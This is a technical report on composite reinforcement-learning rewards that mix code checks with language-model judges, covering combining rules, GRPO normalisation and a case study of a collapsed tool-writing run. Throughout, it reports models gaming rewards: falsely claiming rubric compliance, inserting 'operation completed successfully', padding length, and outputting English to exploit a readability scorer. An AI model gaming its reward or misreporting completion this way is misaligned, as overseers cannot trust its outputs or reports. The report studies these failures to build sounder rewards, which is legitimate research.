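# Hidden interactions between code checks and language-model judges in composite rewards

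## What a composite reward is and where its parts can affect each other

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use this method after a model has learned to predict text, mostly to improve its reasoning, its code and its ability to follow instructions. The reward may come from a program, such as a set of software tests, or from a second language model that grades the answer. A composite reward is a single number determined by at least one program and at least one grading model.

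Composite rewards sometimes reinforce features of a response that nobody meant to reward. A model may learn to write longer responses, sound sure of itself, or state that the task is complete, because doing so raises some part of the reward. An unintended channel is any route by which such a feature raises the reward. The channel may come from one part of the reward alone or only from the combination. The difference matters because a better grading model may fix a flaw in the grading but won't necessarily fix a flaw in the way the scores combine.

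### Code checks and judges

A code check is a deterministic program, such as a unit test, an answer matcher or a format rule, that scores an output. Many papers call it a verifier, and training on code checks alone is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a code check is harder to exploit than a learned scorer, but it limits training to tasks whose outcome a program can check. Even on those tasks it can be too strict. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that answer matchers reject correct math answers written in an unexpected format.

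A judge is a language model that scores an output during training. It usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave this its standard form. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the judge decides separately whether each criterion $c_j$ holds (1) or not (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

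$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Their rubrics had 7 to 20 items per prompt, with essential items weighted 1.0 and optional ones 0.3. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which worked somewhat better. A code check fits the same formula if it is treated as a rubric with one criterion that a program evaluates.

Wolfe lists several known weaknesses of judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own writing. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured outputs from their own model family even under fully objective criteria, and marked wrong answers as meeting those criteria up to 50% of the time. For this reason, careful studies add a reference judge that they use only for evaluation. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026)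 trained a model to write stories, using one of Google's smaller Gemini models to score the stories during training and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a different prompt, for the main evaluation.

Developers mix the two because each misses something that the other catches. A program that runs tests doesn't measure style, consistency or length, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists as possible things to reward besides correctness. In the bug-fixing experiments of Damani and colleagues, a model trained on unit tests alone learned to rewrite whole functions from scratch, even though it was prompted not to. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), on a language model for corporate use, describes a code-checked reward for following instructions that needed correction from a learned quality score, since text can obey every formal rule and still be poor.

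Code checks can also make up for weaknesses in a judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that learn to simulate software environments, for instance by predicting what a terminal would print after a given command. A judge rates each prediction on five dimensions, and for a subset of the data a program also checks whether the prediction is right. The judge's ratings and the program's checks enter the reward at a ratio of nine to one. The small code-checked share helps keep the reward tied to correctness, because flattering phrases cannot change the program's result.

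### Three ways to combine the scores

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model in training. It consists of a reasoning trace $c$, the text the model writes before its answer (also known as chain of thought), and an output $o$, the answer itself. Let $V \in \{0,1\}$ be the verdict of the code check and $J \in [0,1]$ the score from the judge. Three rules for turning them into one reward $R$ are common, with a positive number $\lambda$ setting the judge's weight where it appears:

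- the sum, $R = V + \lambda J$
- the product, $R = VJ$
- the gate, $R = V(1 + \lambda J)$

A gate, in general, is a rule under which the judge's score counts only if the code check passes. The product has this property too, but it treats working outputs more harshly, since one that the judge dislikes can end up with almost nothing. Four invented rollouts, with $\lambda = 0.5$, show the differences:

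| Output | $V$ | $J$ | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works, plain | 1 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| works, polished | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| fails, polished | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, plain | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, a polished output that does not work still earns 0.45.

Real systems seldom match these formulas exactly. Damani and colleagues use the product, but their second factor is a discriminator, a model trained alongside the main one to tell human-written outputs from machine-written ones, rather than a judge with a prompt. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, use the gate for questions over very long documents. A correct answer receives $0.7 + 0.3\,r$, where $r$ is a rubric score, and a wrong answer receives nothing. Up to a constant factor, this is the gate with $\lambda \approx 0.43$. But the usual roles are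 reversed, because a language model decides whether the answer is correct and a simple count of the entities that appear in the response supplies the rubric score. They chose a gate because without one a model could collect rubric points by listing names from the documents instead of solving the problem.

### From rewards to updates

Most of the training runs in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ says how much better it scored than the others in its group:

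$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger advantage having a stronger effect. If two of four rollouts pass a code check and nothing else affects the reward, the passing ones get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones get −1. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including the tokens of the reasoning trace, so a reward that depends only on $o$ still changes how the model reasons. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) starts from this set-up, where the reward depends only on the answer but the update applies to both the reasoning and the answer.

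According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), subtracting the mean in the formula leaves the expected gradient unchanged, while dividing by the standard deviation acts as a step size that adapts to each prompt. Composite rewards often involve unanimous groups, in which all rollouts pass the code check or all fail it. $V$ is then the same for every rollout, so a code-only reward gives each one an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A judge can still rank these rollouts, which is one more reason to add one. Tao and colleagues make this argument for graded scores in general.

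### Inherited bias and interaction

Much of the odd behaviour under a composite reward probably comes from one part alone, though people often attribute it to the mixture. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a run with a rubric judge in which the model increasingly asserted that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation that the prompt asked for, and the judge could still give them high scores. A keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses from step 600 as containing claims of correctness or compliance, though some of those claims may have been true. This can happen without a code check. If a developer adds one and the model keeps making these claims, the composite reward has carried over a bias that the judge already had.

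Something similar happened in a real composite. The models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into their predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more faithful. This too looks like a carried-over bias, since it doesn't depend on the code check.

An interaction is an effect of one reward component that depends on the presence or state of another. To tell it from a carried-over bias, the ideal test trains three copies of the same starting model on the same prompts: one with the code check only, one with the judge only and one with both. Let $f_0$ be the frequency of some feature in the starting model, and $f_V$, $f_J$ and $f_{VJ}$ its frequency after each of the three runs. The interaction is then

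$$I = f_{VJ} - f_V - f_J + f_0$$

Suppose that 5% of the starting model's outputs declare the task complete, and that the rate is still 5% after training with the code check alone. If the rate rises to 40% with the judge alone and to 40% with both, $I$ is zero and the increase under the composite reward comes from the judge's bias. If the rate stays at 5% with the judge alone but rises to 40% with both, $I$ is 35 percentage points. If it rises to 40% with the judge alone but stays at 5% with both, $I$ is −35 points, which would mean that the code check suppresses the habit.

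Two runs with identical rewards can differ by chance, so each condition needs several repeats. A frequency already close to 100% also cannot rise much further, whatever the rewards do. Under GRPO, $\lambda$ cancels out of the advantage in a judge-only run, so the judge acts at full strength there, while in the mixture it shares the update with the code check. Some of the difference between the runs may therefore reflect the judge's weaker influence in the mixture.

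In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test with a real judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with an answer checker only, with a rubric judge only, and with the product of the two. The judge compared each response with a reference solution and scored the quality of the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. With the checker alone, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems peaked at 46.3%. With the judge alone, it rose to 44.0%, stalled as the responses grew longer, then fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward rose to its maximum. With the product, accuracy peaked at 46.7% and did not collapse, and responses reached about 1,700 tokens, compared with roughly 6,500 for the judge alone. The length bias therefore came from the judge, and multiplying its score by the checker's prevented most of the effect, which is a beneficial negative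 interaction. No run used a plain sum, so it is unclear whether adding the two scores would have offered the same protection.

Damani and colleagues ran the same three conditions on bug fixing, with the discriminator in place of the judge. With unit tests alone as the reward, accuracy was high but the model rewrote code wholesale. The discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. Multiplying the two rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. On these two measures, each component seems to have contributed about as much as it did alone, as we would expect if they interacted little.

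### Why adding scores creates no interaction by itself

Policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, maximises the expected reward. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, the gradient of that expectation is the average, over rollouts, of the reward times $\nabla \log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model produces the rollout. The reward enters this expression as a plain factor, so for the sum rule the gradient splits:

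$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[V + \lambda J] = \mathbb{E}[(V + \lambda J)\,\nabla \log p] = \mathbb{E}[V\,\nabla \log p] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[J\,\nabla \log p]$$

The first term on the right is the gradient of code-only training, and the second is $\lambda$ times the gradient of judge-only training. At any given state of the model, the update for the mixture follows the sum of the two. This requires $V$ and $J$ each to depend only on the rollout, not on the other score. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, after normalisation, the update still follows a weighted sum of the separate gradients if the means and standard deviations are treated as constants. In actual training, those statistics change with the rollouts.

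A gate behaves differently. Let $\alpha$ be the pass rate, the probability that a rollout passes the code check, and let $m$ be the judge's average score among the rollouts that pass. The expected reward under the gate is $\alpha(1 + \lambda m)$, and by the product rule of calculus its gradient is

$$(1 + \lambda m)\,\nabla \alpha + \lambda \alpha\, \nabla m$$

The gradient term for the judge's preferences, $\nabla m$, is now multiplied by the pass rate $\alpha$. When 2% of rollouts pass, this term is a fiftieth of the size it would be if all passed. For the plain product, the gradient is $m\,\nabla\alpha + \alpha\,\nabla m$, so a judge that scores working outputs low makes $m$ small and also weakens the training signal for correctness. (Damani and colleagues similarly factor their reward into a pass rate and a measure of likeness to human work.) These interactions are built into the reward,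 and developers who choose a gate usually want the dependence on $\alpha$.

### Four places where interactions enter

If adding two fixed scores doesn't create an interaction between them, any interaction must arise elsewhere, and it can do so in four places.

One place where the parts can affect each other is the judge's input. If the judge reads the reasoning trace $c$ as well as the output $o$, any reasoning habit that the code check encourages can also change the judge's score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* prevents this by extracting only the predicted text before judging, so self-praise in the reasoning does not affect the score.

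The parts can also affect each other through the combining rule, which determines whether the judge's points depend on the code check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes a reward that added behavioural components to correctness. At step 1302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The collection proposes counting the behavioural components only when the answer is correct.

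Normalising the total reward can make its components affect each other even when they are simply added. If every response in a group gets the same code-check score $V$, GRPO cancels $V$ when it subtracts the group mean. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales even small differences in the judge's scores to a standard deviation of one, however low the developer set the judge's weight $\lambda$. Methods such as *GDPO* (2026) normalise each score separately before adding, which changes the result again.

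Finally, each component changes which rollouts the other scores. The two gradients add at every step, but over many updates, a code check that favours long, careful solutions will give a judge that favours length more and more text to reward. The final method of Tan and colleagues makes this dependence explicit by letting the judge score only correct rollouts. As the model improved, the fraction of training in which the judge's score was active grew from about 30% to 70%.

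## Adding scores before or after normalisation

The simplest way to train on several rewards is to add them up for each rollout and let GRPO normalise the total. *GDPO* (NVIDIA) and *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) both argue for normalising each reward separately before adding them. Neither paper used a judge with a rubric during training, so the results apply only indirectly to composite rewards. But the arithmetic is the same wherever the scores come from, and it determines how much a judge's score counts on each prompt.

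### Different totals, same advantages

*GDPO* starts with a small example of two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (*GDPO* uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$. With the population version used elsewhere in this report, the advantages would be −1 and 1.) So a rollout that meets both goals when the other meets neither gets no more reinforcement than if it had met only one.

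GDPO, the method, computes a separate advantage for each reward $r_k$ within the group and then adds these with weights $w_k$:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step normalises these sums over the whole training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Before that step, rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 2 get advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice the values for totals of 0 and 1. Totals of 1 and 2 still give −0.71 and 0.71, which seems right because those rollouts differ on only one reward.

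The paper also overstates GDPO's ability to recover trade-offs hidden behind equal totals. Its example has three rollouts with $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of zero. GDPO's separate advantages are non-zero, at (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for $r_1$ and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for $r_2$, but they cancel at equal weights, and the batch step cannot restore them. Whenever two equally weighted pass/fail rewards add up to the same total in every rollout of a group, the model learns nothing about the trade-off between them under either method. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the methods differ. GRPO scales the 0.1 gap between the totals up to full size, while GDPO gives advantages a tenth as large before the batch step.

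With graded scores, the loss of distinctions can substantially harm training. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images. Judges scored each caption's correctness, its coverage of a reference caption and its language, and a length rule in code set the language score to zero for captions that were much too short or too long. This is one of the few rewards in this literature that combine code and judges, though the code played a small part. The model scored 52.0 on a benchmark of correctness and completeness when the rewards were normalised separately, but 38.0 when they were summed first, below the 43.3 it scored before training.

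### NVIDIA's experiments

In NVIDIA's own experiments, code computed all the rewards. For tool calling, one reward checked the format of the output (0 or 1) and another compared the tool names and parameters with reference calls (−3 to 3). The mathematics runs rewarded a matching answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The coding runs rewarded the share of tests passed, compiling and running without errors, and a response under the length limit. Only programs that passed every test could earn the length reward.

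| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
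| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1 7B | tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | over the length limit | 83.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO did better on most measures, usually by a few points. The tool-calling figures are the most reliable because they are averages over five training runs. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, both methods left the models less accurate than before training, but GDPO lost less accuracy in exchange for much shorter responses.

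A simpler fix is to keep the sum but not divide by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 2 would then count for more than totals of 0 and 1. NVIDIA tried this on tool calling, again with five runs. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO, but none of the outputs had the correct format. One plausible reason is that the correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one. When the rollouts in a group tie on correctness, the training signal for format is weak unless dividing by the standard deviation strengthens it.

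### When one reward is much easier than the other

In the mathematics runs, the models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under either method, while correctness dropped. The natural response is to lower the weight on length, and NVIDIA tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with the 7-billion-parameter model. The share of AIME responses over the length limit was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9% respectively under GRPO, and 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9% under GDPO. Before training it was 85.6%, so even cutting the weight to a quarter barely loosened the constraint.

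Under GRPO, normalisation probably explains part of this. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, only the length reward varies, and normalisation cancels its weight. The weight does not cancel under GDPO, but the pattern was much the same, so most of the effect seems to come from the length reward being easy to earn on almost any prompt.

Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. At equal weights, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO, and the share of overlong responses rose to 29.2% and 12.3% respectively. The length reward's weight also began to affect the results. Under GRPO, lowering it to 0.25 raised the overlong share steadily to 51.2% and accuracy to 56.8%.

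A developer could also have got much of the benefit of GDPO's separate normalisation here by using GRPO with a conditional reward and a well-chosen weight. With the conditional reward at full weight, GDPO led GRPO by an average of 2.1 points over five mathematics benchmarks (70.4% against 68.3%), but at a weight of 0.25 the lead was 0.6 points.

### Rewards that vary more count for more

Ichihara and colleagues arrive at nearly the same remedy, without the batch step, from a different complaint. They calculate how strongly each reward correlates with the final advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated with one another and the group is large, the correlation for reward $k$ under GRPO is

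$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. Take two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model is in effect training on the second reward. After separate normalisation both correlations are 0.71. Dropping the division by the standard deviation does nothing about this problem, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number leaves the correlations as they were.

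The first test used a toy problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while normalising each reward separately improved all three.

The paper's translation experiments are closer to a composite reward. For English to Japanese, one reward was BLEURT, a trained model that scores translation quality, and the other was jReadability, a program that scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. Readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, the learned quality score had too little influence, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model exploited the readability program. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its quality score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In some cases it returned simple English instead of Japanese, which the program scored at 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, used only as a reference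 judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were normalised separately.

For English-to-Chinese translation, both rewards were trained models. After GRPO training, the Llama model answered in a language other than Chinese 68.7% of the time, up from 14.7% before training. Separate normalisation reduced this to 5.6%. Closing a loophole in the readability scorer worked better, as a large penalty for non-Chinese output reduced the rate to 1.2% under plain GRPO.

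A third experiment, on general instructions, paired a reward model that favours long responses with a length rule written in code. GRPO raised the reward model's score and lowered the length score. Normalising the two scores separately left both very near their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but the same result would occur if the model had learned very little.

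They also tried rescaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured once on an older dataset. This kept the model from exploiting readability too, which suggests that the relative scale of the rewards matters more than recomputing the mean and standard deviation for every group. They warn that these statistics differ between kinds of text, so fixed values may make training unstable.

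### The judge's growing influence in unanimous groups

The standard deviation of a code check depends on its pass rate $p$. It equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the rollouts pass and zero when all of them do. As a model masters the check, the judge therefore gains influence even if its weight stays the same.

Suppose the judge gives four rollouts scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80, and the reward is the plain sum $V + J$. The table shows the advantages from adding the scores before and after normalisation, both when only the first two rollouts pass the code check and when all four pass. It leaves out GDPO's batch step.

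| Method | Code results | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum, then normalise | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.98 | 1.02 | −1.02 | −0.98 |
| sum, then normalise | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| normalise, then sum | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.41 | −2.41 | −1.00 |
| normalise, then sum | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

Adding the scores before normalisation turns the judge's gap of 0.02 between the first two rollouts into an advantage difference of about 0.04 when two of the four rollouts pass. When all four pass, the difference is 1.41, about 36 times larger. Reducing the judge's weight increases this ratio. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference falls to 0.004 in the mixed group but stays at 1.41 in the unanimous one.

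Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this in general. Implementations add a tiny constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-6}$, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If all rollouts in a group get the same main reward, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{J_i - \mathrm{mean}(J)}{\mathrm{std}(J) + \epsilon/\lambda}$$

so the weight only matters when it is small enough for $\epsilon/\lambda$ to rival the spread of the scores. In their experiments the main reward was agreement with the majority answer and the extra one came from the model's own token probabilities, so no judge took part. They also note that a large advantage does not guarantee an equally large change in the weights, which depends on the gradients and on limits that the algorithm places on each update.

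How quickly the judge comes to determine the advantages depends on how often every rollout in a group gets the same result from the checker. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, eight independent rollouts will all pass in 43% of cases, and at a 99% success rate this rises to 92%. Tan and colleagues measured something similar in their checker-only run, where the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. If a developer added a judge to such a run with a plain sum, most rollouts late in training would get their advantages from the judge alone, including those in groups where every answer is wrong. A gate would remove the judge's effect in those groups, but not in groups where every answer is right.

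*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence that this can ruin a training run. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model carried out household tasks in a text simulator for a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. It also predicted what it would observe next, and a program gave it a small reward, with weight 0.1, when those predictions became more accurate from one step to the next. In groups where every attempt failed, this small reward was almost the only thing that varied. The success rate ended at 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward, because the model had settled into situations it could predict perfectly. Reducing the weight tenfold did not help. Removing the division by the standard deviation restored success to 51.6%, and discarding the all-fail groups restored it to 39.6%. Most of these results come from single runs, but the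 difference between 1% and 50% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The change that rescued Wang's runs also left NVIDIA's tool-calling model with no correctly formatted outputs. The results probably differed because the small reward served different purposes. NVIDIA wanted the model to learn the format, so amplifying that reward in unanimous groups was useful, but in Wang's runs the amplified reward drew the model away from the task.

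The effect of normalising a judge's scores depends largely on whether a gap of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise, and concludes that dividing by the standard deviation helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. With a learned reward model on open-ended prompts, removing the division improved both quality and diversity. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum variance of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. In the worked example, the reward variance falls from 0.26 to 0.0002 once all four rollouts pass, so the minimum rises about 1,300-fold. If the judge would swap its 0.80 and 0.82 on a second reading, the model receives a full-strength update based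 on a random ranking.

Amplification is not always harmful. Gwak and Ritter trained with it and gained about two points over four benchmarks. To tell the two situations apart, they propose a control that randomly shuffles the extra scores among the rollouts that agree with the majority. This keeps the size of every advantage but removes the link to content, so a gain that survives the shuffle does not come from what the scores measure.

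### What separate normalisation does to a judge

Under separate normalisation, the gap between the first two rollouts in the table is 1.41 whether two or four rollouts pass. This removes the interaction, because the judge's influence no longer depends on the code check's results. But it does so by scaling the judge's small differences up to full size in every group, including the mixed groups, where normalising the sum had kept them tiny.

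Separate normalisation can therefore give a failing output a higher advantage than a passing one. If the judge scores stay the same but rollouts 1 and 3 pass instead, the advantages are 1.00, 0.41, −0.41 and −1.00. Training then reinforces rollout 2, which fails the check, and discourages rollout 3, which passes, because the judge's scores for them differ by 0.04. With the sum, they would have received −0.98 and 0.98. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout can also get a negative advantage under a summed reward, but a failing rollout could overtake a passing one there only if the judge's weighted scores differed by more than the value of passing. The judge's weight does regain its meaning under separate normalisation, and in this group any weight below about 0.7 restores the right order. Equal weights, which Ichihara and colleagues use, do not.

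The results outside NVIDIA are mixed. In Wang's setting, GDPO-style normalisation prevented the collapse but ended at 31.2%, well below the 49.5% reached without any extra reward. *What Broke & Why* reports that four GDPO variants failed or did not learn when tested on a search agent, which supports its advice to gate the secondary rewards instead.

The two ideas can be combined. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) normalises accuracy separately and adds the judge's verdicts as a bounded term for each reasoning step, so that a rollout cannot distort the accuracy baseline by gaming the rubric. Tan and colleagues use the judge to score only correct rollouts. They normalise its scores among those rollouts and the checker's results over the whole group. Their model reached 51.3% on the olympiad problems, compared with 46.7% for the product. This is the most direct evidence that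 the order of normalisation matters for a real mixture of answer checker and judge.

They give two explanations for the gap. The first is that a single normalisation suppresses the judge's signal in groups that mix right and wrong answers, and the arithmetic confirms this. If a group has two wrong answers and two correct ones that the judge scores 1 and 0.5, the correct answers' advantages differ by 1.2 under the product and by 2 under separate normalisation. The second explanation is that all-correct groups with similar judge scores give almost no advantage under the product. This is doubtful, because the product in such a group is simply the judge's score, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up its small differences, exactly as their own method does. If the order of normalisation produced the gain, it probably did so in the mixed groups, where the model had not yet mastered the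 check.

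## Generated tools that fail the code check but earn credit from the judge

A summed reward can give points to polished but broken outputs, and these points matter most while the model still often fails the code check. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, blame such partial credit for the collapse of a training run, and they draw five design principles from that run. Most of their advice is reasonable, but the run is weak evidence for it because their figures suggest that the broken outputs earned nothing from the judge.

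### The tools and their reward

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to write small software tools. In each build task, the model sees four solved examples of a puzzle, such as counting the 1s in a binary number, and writes a Python function that should solve any puzzle of that kind. It also writes a schema, a structured description of the function's name and parameters. The model that later uses the tool sees only the schema, so the tool is useless if the schema names a function that isn't in the code.

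In the run that collapsed, the reward for a build task was

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{eval}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{judge}}$$

The format score came from a code check, which gave 0.5 if the code contained the schema's function and another 0.5 if the parameters matched. Failing either test ended the rollout. If the tool passed, a language model tried to answer eight test questions by calling it, and $r_{\text{eval}}$ was the share of questions the model got right. The judge, a fixed 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, rated the tool's quality with a score of up to 1, with −0.5 for code that contained a syntax error.

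### What happened at step 6

The evidence comes from one run with seven logged updates:

| Step | Total reward | Test questions | Judge | Failed the check | Function missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.363 | 0.386 | 0.460 | 34.9% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 1.809 | 0.466 | 0.614 | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2.026 | 0.557 | 0.670 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.043 | 0.684 | 0.710 | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 2.123 | 0.662 | 0.722 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
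| 6 | 1.641 | 0.500 | 0.561 | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.332 | 0.453 | 28.6% | 14.1% |

At step 6, the model began to write several functions with plausible names, but the function name in the schema matched none of them. Tam and colleagues call this naming drift. Mismatched parameters became more common at the same time.

The extra failures on the code check explain nearly all of the drop at step 6. Another possible cause was a change after step 5, when the model that answers the test questions was replaced with a copy of the model in training. But with the tools that reached it, this new evaluator still answered an average of 5.26 of 8 questions correctly, compared with 5.44 before the change. Multiplying 5.26/8 by the 76.1% of tools that passed the check gives 0.500, which matches the logged score.

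Tools that fail the code check explain only part of the drop in score at step 7. The score was 0.332 and 71.4% of tools passed, so the passing tools averaged only about 3.7 of 8 questions right. If they had scored as well as at step 5, the overall score would have been 0.49. Roughly half of the fall between steps 5 and 7 has some other cause, either worse tools or a worse evaluator.

### Did the broken tools earn anything?

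Tam and colleagues attribute the drift to mismatched penalties. When the schema's function was missing, the check gave zero, but the code that processed the judge's rating only halved that rating. They calculate that if the judge scored such a tool 0.4, the tool would still earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and training could reinforce it.

Elsewhere in the same appendix they write that rollouts that failed the check ended before the judge ran. In that case the broken tools earned nothing, and the logs fit this version better. If failed tools count as zero in the judge's average, the passing tools averaged 0.741 at step 5 and 0.737 at step 6, which is almost no change. If failed tools had received half the usual score, the average at step 6 would have been about 0.65 instead of 0.561. (This assumes that the judge's average covers all rollouts, as the average for the test questions does.)

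Even if the judge had scored the broken tools, 0.2 points would rarely have put them above their group's average, since the average reward in this run never fell below 1.36. A broken tool could have beaten that average only if nearly every other tool in its group had failed too.

The second explanation in the same appendix, that the model overgeneralised a style, seems more plausible to me than the first.

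Tools with several helper functions had done well on the test questions in steps 3 to 5, and the judge's prompt included praise for "well-decomposed functions". By step 6 the model was writing so many helpers that the name in the schema no longer matched any of them. The judge may have contributed, but only through its scores for tools that passed the code check, and a gate would not have removed those scores. The drift might also have happened without a judge, since the test questions rewarded the same style. Repeating the run without the judge would have helped to settle this, but the appendix reports no such run.

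### The repair and the final system

To fix this, Tam and colleagues set the judge's score to zero when the schema's function was missing and kept halving it for milder mismatches. They also rewrote the judge's prompt to include two examples of bad tools and instructions to look for the function first, give zero if it was absent, and give lower clarity marks to code that spread the work over many functions. They give no figures for the run after these changes.

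The published version of the final system does not appear to include the repair. Its reward formula still halves the judge's score when the schema and the code do not match, and a mismatch no longer ends the rollout. A mismatched tool can therefore earn up to 0.5 from the judge, which is the partial credit that the appendix warns against. The published judge prompt lacks the new instruction and examples. It also lists "solve" as a poor, generic function name, although the code check requires every function to be named "solve".

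The system still worked well. On ten kinds of puzzle the model had not trained on, it scored 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without. On questions about large tables, the figures were 40.4% and 18.3%, and on questions about images the judge made no difference. If the published formula is accurate, a system can give partial credit to broken tools and still get good results.

### The five principles

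Tam and colleagues recommend the following:

1. An error that is fatal under the code check should also score zero with the judge.
2. The judge's prompt should repeat every constraint that the check enforces.
3. Developers should log the rate of each kind of violation separately.
4. The judge's score should count only if the output passes the check.
5. Structural rules belong in code, not in the judge's rubric.

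If the broken tools already scored zero, principles 1 and 4 would have changed nothing in this run, so the case for them has to rest on arithmetic and other experiments. Repeating the constraints in the prompt would not have helped much either, since the tools that broke them never reached the judge. Giving lower marks for sprawling code was more likely to work because it applied to tools that passed the code check.

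The run supports separate logging, though more for diagnosis than for early warning. Tam and colleagues suggest an alert when more than 10% of tools fail the check. It would have gone off at step 6, the same step at which the total reward fell sharply. At step 5, the rate of missing functions was 0.0%. The separate rates were useful because they showed that the schemas had broken and the evaluator had not.

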